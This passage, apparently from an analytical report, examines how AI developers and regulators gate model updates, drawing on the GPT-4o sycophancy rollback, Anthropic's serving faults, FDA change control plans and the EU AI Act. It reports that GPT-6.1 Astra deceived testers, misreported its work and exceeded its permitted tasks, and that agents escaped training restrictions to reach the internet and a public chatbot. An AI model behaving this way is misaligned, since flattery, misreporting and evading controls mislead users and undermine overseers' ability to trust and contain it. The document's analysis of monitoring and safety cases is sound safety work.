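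OpenAI therefore had good scores but uneasy testers, and people had to decide which mattered more. They chose to launch because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

The A/B test was probably a worse check than it appeared. Its measurements included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the candidate had been trained partly on similar ratings. If people tend to rate agreement highly, training makes the model more agreeable, and the A/B test then records this as an improvement. Adding users would have made the measurement more precise but left the bias in place. An operator needs at least one check whose errors don't come from the same source as the training reward, such as a test of whether the model keeps a correct answer when a user wrongly rejects it.

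The release itself happened too quickly for monitoring to limit the damage:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins, which takes about 24 hours |

A gradual release limits exposure only if each stage lasts longer than it takes to recognise a fault. Here the rollout took two days and recognising the fault took about three. If a model had a consolidation step every night, three more updates would be built on the faulty one by the time the operator recognised the fault. The two-part response is useful in such cases because a new system prompt can reduce harm within hours while engineers restore the old weights.

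After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the deployment process, planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

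Letting testers block a launch would stop some good updates, but the account doesn't record how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have doubts about 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. An update that testers doubt then has a 31% chance of being bad. That is too high to ignore, but rejecting every such update would discard more good ones than bad ones. The sensible response is to hold the release and test whether the doubt is justified. If testers call the new version "slightly off", for example, graders can compare conversations in which the old and new versions answer the same insecure or angry user, and choose between them without knowing which is which.

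### Faults in the serving system

A model can also get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs its Claude models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
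- A late-August change to the way Claude selects tokens exposed a compiler fault, which could remove the most probable token from consideration.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements. Engineers also try them by hand and release them first to small "canary" groups. The faults still reached users. The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

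A low rate of routing errors barely changes an ordinary benchmark score. If an operator sent 1,000 questions through a system with a 0.8% routing error rate, about eight would reach the wrong server. Even if half of those answers became wrong, the score would fall by 0.4 points, which is less than the 1.3-point standard error of a score near 80%. The serving check in Schröder's release gate repeats at most eight answers, and at that error rate all eight would reach the right server 94% of the time.

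Such a fault can affect a much larger share of users than of requests, because each user sends many requests. At an error rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 50 requests has about a 33% chance of at least one error if the errors are independent. These errors were clustered, since a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. An operator who compared results by user or by server would find this kind of fault sooner than one who averaged all requests.

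Anthropic says the faults were also missed because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model can print a stray character in the middle of a task and still reach the right answer, so a benchmark that grades only the answer records a success even though the user saw an obvious fault. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Users' reports reached the company in early August, but they were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints, and the open investigation began only late in the month. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

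In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler fault. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler fault. Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back Sonnet 4, although engineers could not reproduce the fault there. This was reasonable because returning to the old code had little downside and an undetected fault could have continued for weeks.

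Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Continuous tests are easier to interpret than tests of a new candidate because the weights haven't changed, so any lasting drop beyond the noise must come from the serving system or the test.

On 22 September, nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because the earlier evaluation had been misconfigured, according to the change log in the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). A gate that compared a new candidate with the old scores would have counted part of the correction as an effect of the update.

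### GPT-6.1 Astra, the release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because of how it behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without checking back.

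The model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two results may be connected, since a model that persists has more occasions to use a tool it shouldn't. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. OpenAI evidently did not let the gain in persistence offset this shortfall, as a weighted total could have done.

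OpenAI ran tests and compared the results with some standard, but none of these public reports gives a score, a margin or a rule that blocked the release automatically. Jain's description sounds like a judgement by people who had reviewed the results, though the company may have had numerical limits that it did not publish.

In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent other than GPT-6.1 Astra got around a restriction during a training run and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but did not stop the run, which continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI ended it. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

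The rules adopted after the GPT-4o rollback, under which deception can block a launch, may have contributed to the outcome. But the 2026 decision was also easier than the one in 2025, when the people in charge had good measurements and a vague doubt. In 2026 they had tests that showed the problem directly, and the company was already under scrutiny after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July.

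OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that frontier training restarted on 1 October without internet access. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes gains in professional work but gives no scores for scope or honesty, so it doesn't show how much the new version improved on the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If the same tests guided the extra training, passing them would also be weaker evidence of improvement than passing new ones.

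### Safety cases before training continues

A gate that tests models only after training cannot prevent harm that an agent does during training. On 28 September 2026, the day it announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

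*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. Suppose the claim is that the next month of training can't harm anyone outside the company. The argument might be that the agents can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice an attempt, and that staff would stop the run in time. Each part needs evidence, and a reviewer can reject the case because one part is missing even if every measured score is good. The incident of 20 September would count against the claims about internet access and a timely stop, although the monitor did notice the attempt.

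*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It defines development to include fine-tuning, so a consolidation step would count as development.

OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Its stated reason is that each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, gives several operational details:

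- Several senior managers review the case, such as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
- The managers responsible for the run answer for the safety case and for the response to incidents, including in their performance reviews.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.
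- The developer can trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating or grading training data.

The automatic pause helps when nobody responds to an alert, but not when staff acknowledge the alert and then take two hours to act. Having several reviewers, like having several tests, helps only if they make different mistakes. Reviewers who all rely on the same document may all miss a danger it omits.

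Evidence for such a case should include serious attempts to break it. After July, OpenAI reduced its training systems' internet connections but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. When it set AI agents to attack these services, the agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, so a written argument that the remaining connections were harmless would have been wrong.

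By November the proposal had become at least partly company practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. It divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and before each advance people conduct a safety review informed by tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

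### When a changed model needs new testing

Large developers also have policies for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of three leading companies call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. It is hard to decide when a frequently updated model has changed enough to need these evaluations again.

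The early policies used numbers. OpenAI's first framework required tests at least every time the effective compute used in training doubled, as a forum post titled *OpenAI preparedness framework* summarises it. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used larger multiples, but added time limits to catch gradual gains from fine-tuning. All three have since moved toward judgement about capability:

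| Company | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective compute doubles | The new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
| Anthropic | Effective compute grows fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements accumulate | Risk Reports every three to six months, with further analysis for a significantly more capable model |
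| Google DeepMind | Effective compute grows sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress accumulate | A later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

The later triggers come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 of February 2026 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. That framework also names two cases that a compute count would miss: a small update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and a change in conditions, such as allowing customers to fine-tune the model, that means the old reports no longer apply.

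A trigger based only on compute would be useless for consolidation steps. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and each nightly update uses 100 million, doubling the raw computation would take 150,000 updates, or about 400 years. A trigger based on capability can respond sooner, but the developer has to test a candidate to detect a change. In practice this means running a short set of automated tests on every candidate and a full evaluation when a test score changes. Time limits are a useful addition because they apply even if those tests miss a change.

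All three policies would probably have missed the flattery fault in GPT-4o, because they cover catastrophic misuse and loss of control. An operator can't use them in place of an ordinary gate.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a developer that deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model to publish a new report on it. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models that fall under this law or the EU AI Act. It applies to externally deployed models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

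A numerical trigger may return in another form. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed shared limits in late 2026 that developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. Perplexity would be among the measures used to judge when a model reaches a limit, though the exact threshold remains open. It would measure a model's general progress, not whether the model is safe. For their figures to be comparable, developers would have to agree on a secret reference text and calculate perplexity per byte rather than per token.

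### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Nobody could write and review a full safety argument every night. A regulator can instead approve a defined type of change and the test it must pass, then let the manufacturer make any change that meets those terms. The FDA does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress explicitly authorized this in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

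The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA's guidance for software that uses AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025), asks for three parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer sets out | Equivalent in an update gate |
|---|---|---|
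| Description of modifications | The specific changes it plans, and whether they will be automatic or manual and the same for all users | Which consolidation steps the gate may consider |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test against acceptance criteria, and deploy and monitor the update | Training procedure, test suites, margins and rollout |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and how the protocol controls the risks | The reasons for those tests and margins |

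If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer can't use the plan to release it. The requirement to assess changes together addresses the mistake in the GPT-4o update, where each change looked good on its own.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the agency's 2021 action plan for AI in medical software highlights the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan. In the main study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients, and heart specialists judged whether the images were good enough for four basic assessments. The images were good enough in 98.8% of patients for each of three assessments (the size of the left ventricle, its function, and fluid around the heart) and in 92.5% for the fourth, the size of the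 right ventricle.

Those results describe the original version and don't set limits for later ones. The regulation that the FDA created for this type of device, 21 CFR 892.2100, requires a protocol for future changes, which must identify how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For changes within the protocol's scope, the manufacturer has to specify the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis. The regulation doesn't set a number, so the acceptable drop for, say, images of the right ventricle depends on the plan that the FDA authorised.

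The FDA's discussion paper of April 2019 gives a hypothetical example of software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as the software detects at least as many unstable patients as before. An update that does this can go ahead. Another update also learns to predict instability 15 minutes in advance. Even if it works very well, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover prediction. A typical metric gate would accept both updates, because it checks only scores.

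The statistical requirements are the same as for any other gate. Suppose a plan allows the share of unstable patients detected to fall by 2 percentage points. Under the assumptions of the earlier non-inferiority example, the test requires about 1,550 unstable patients. If 5% of patients become unstable, the manufacturer needs records from about 31,000 patients.

Section 515C also contains a rule against one form of bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new device's maker has to compare it with the version that the FDA authorised before those changes. This stops small losses from accumulating from one product to the next. To prevent the same problem within a single product, the plan itself has to set a fixed reference.

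### The EU AI Act on modifications

The EU AI Act makes a similar exception for planned changes. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or credit scoring, which have to pass a conformity assessment before sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if either of these is true:

- The initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
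- It alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to include the technical measures that keep the system compliant. An update gate with fixed tests and margins would fit naturally in the description, although the Act doesn't mention one.

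Suppose a provider documents that it will retrain its hiring software each month on new applications and reject any version whose error rates for men and women differ by more than 2 percentage points. A monthly update within that limit needs no new assessment. If the provider starts using the same software to decide whom to dismiss, the purpose has changed, and the software needs a new assessment even if its test scores are good.

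The AI Act differs from the American system mainly in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews a change control plan before authorising it. For most uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so no outside body has to approve the margins first. Authorities can examine the documentation later, but a provider that chose a generous margin might make many updates before anyone questioned it.

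The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers will therefore have to decide whether years of small updates add up to a significant change. Comparing each update only with the model it would replace would not show this.

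Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the original provider's later training as part of the same model's life, so the provider's duties continue through every update. The guidelines treat another company that modifies the model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is as much compute as 50,000 of the nightly updates. The threshold determines who has to write documentation, but it does not measure how harmful a modification is, since Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples.
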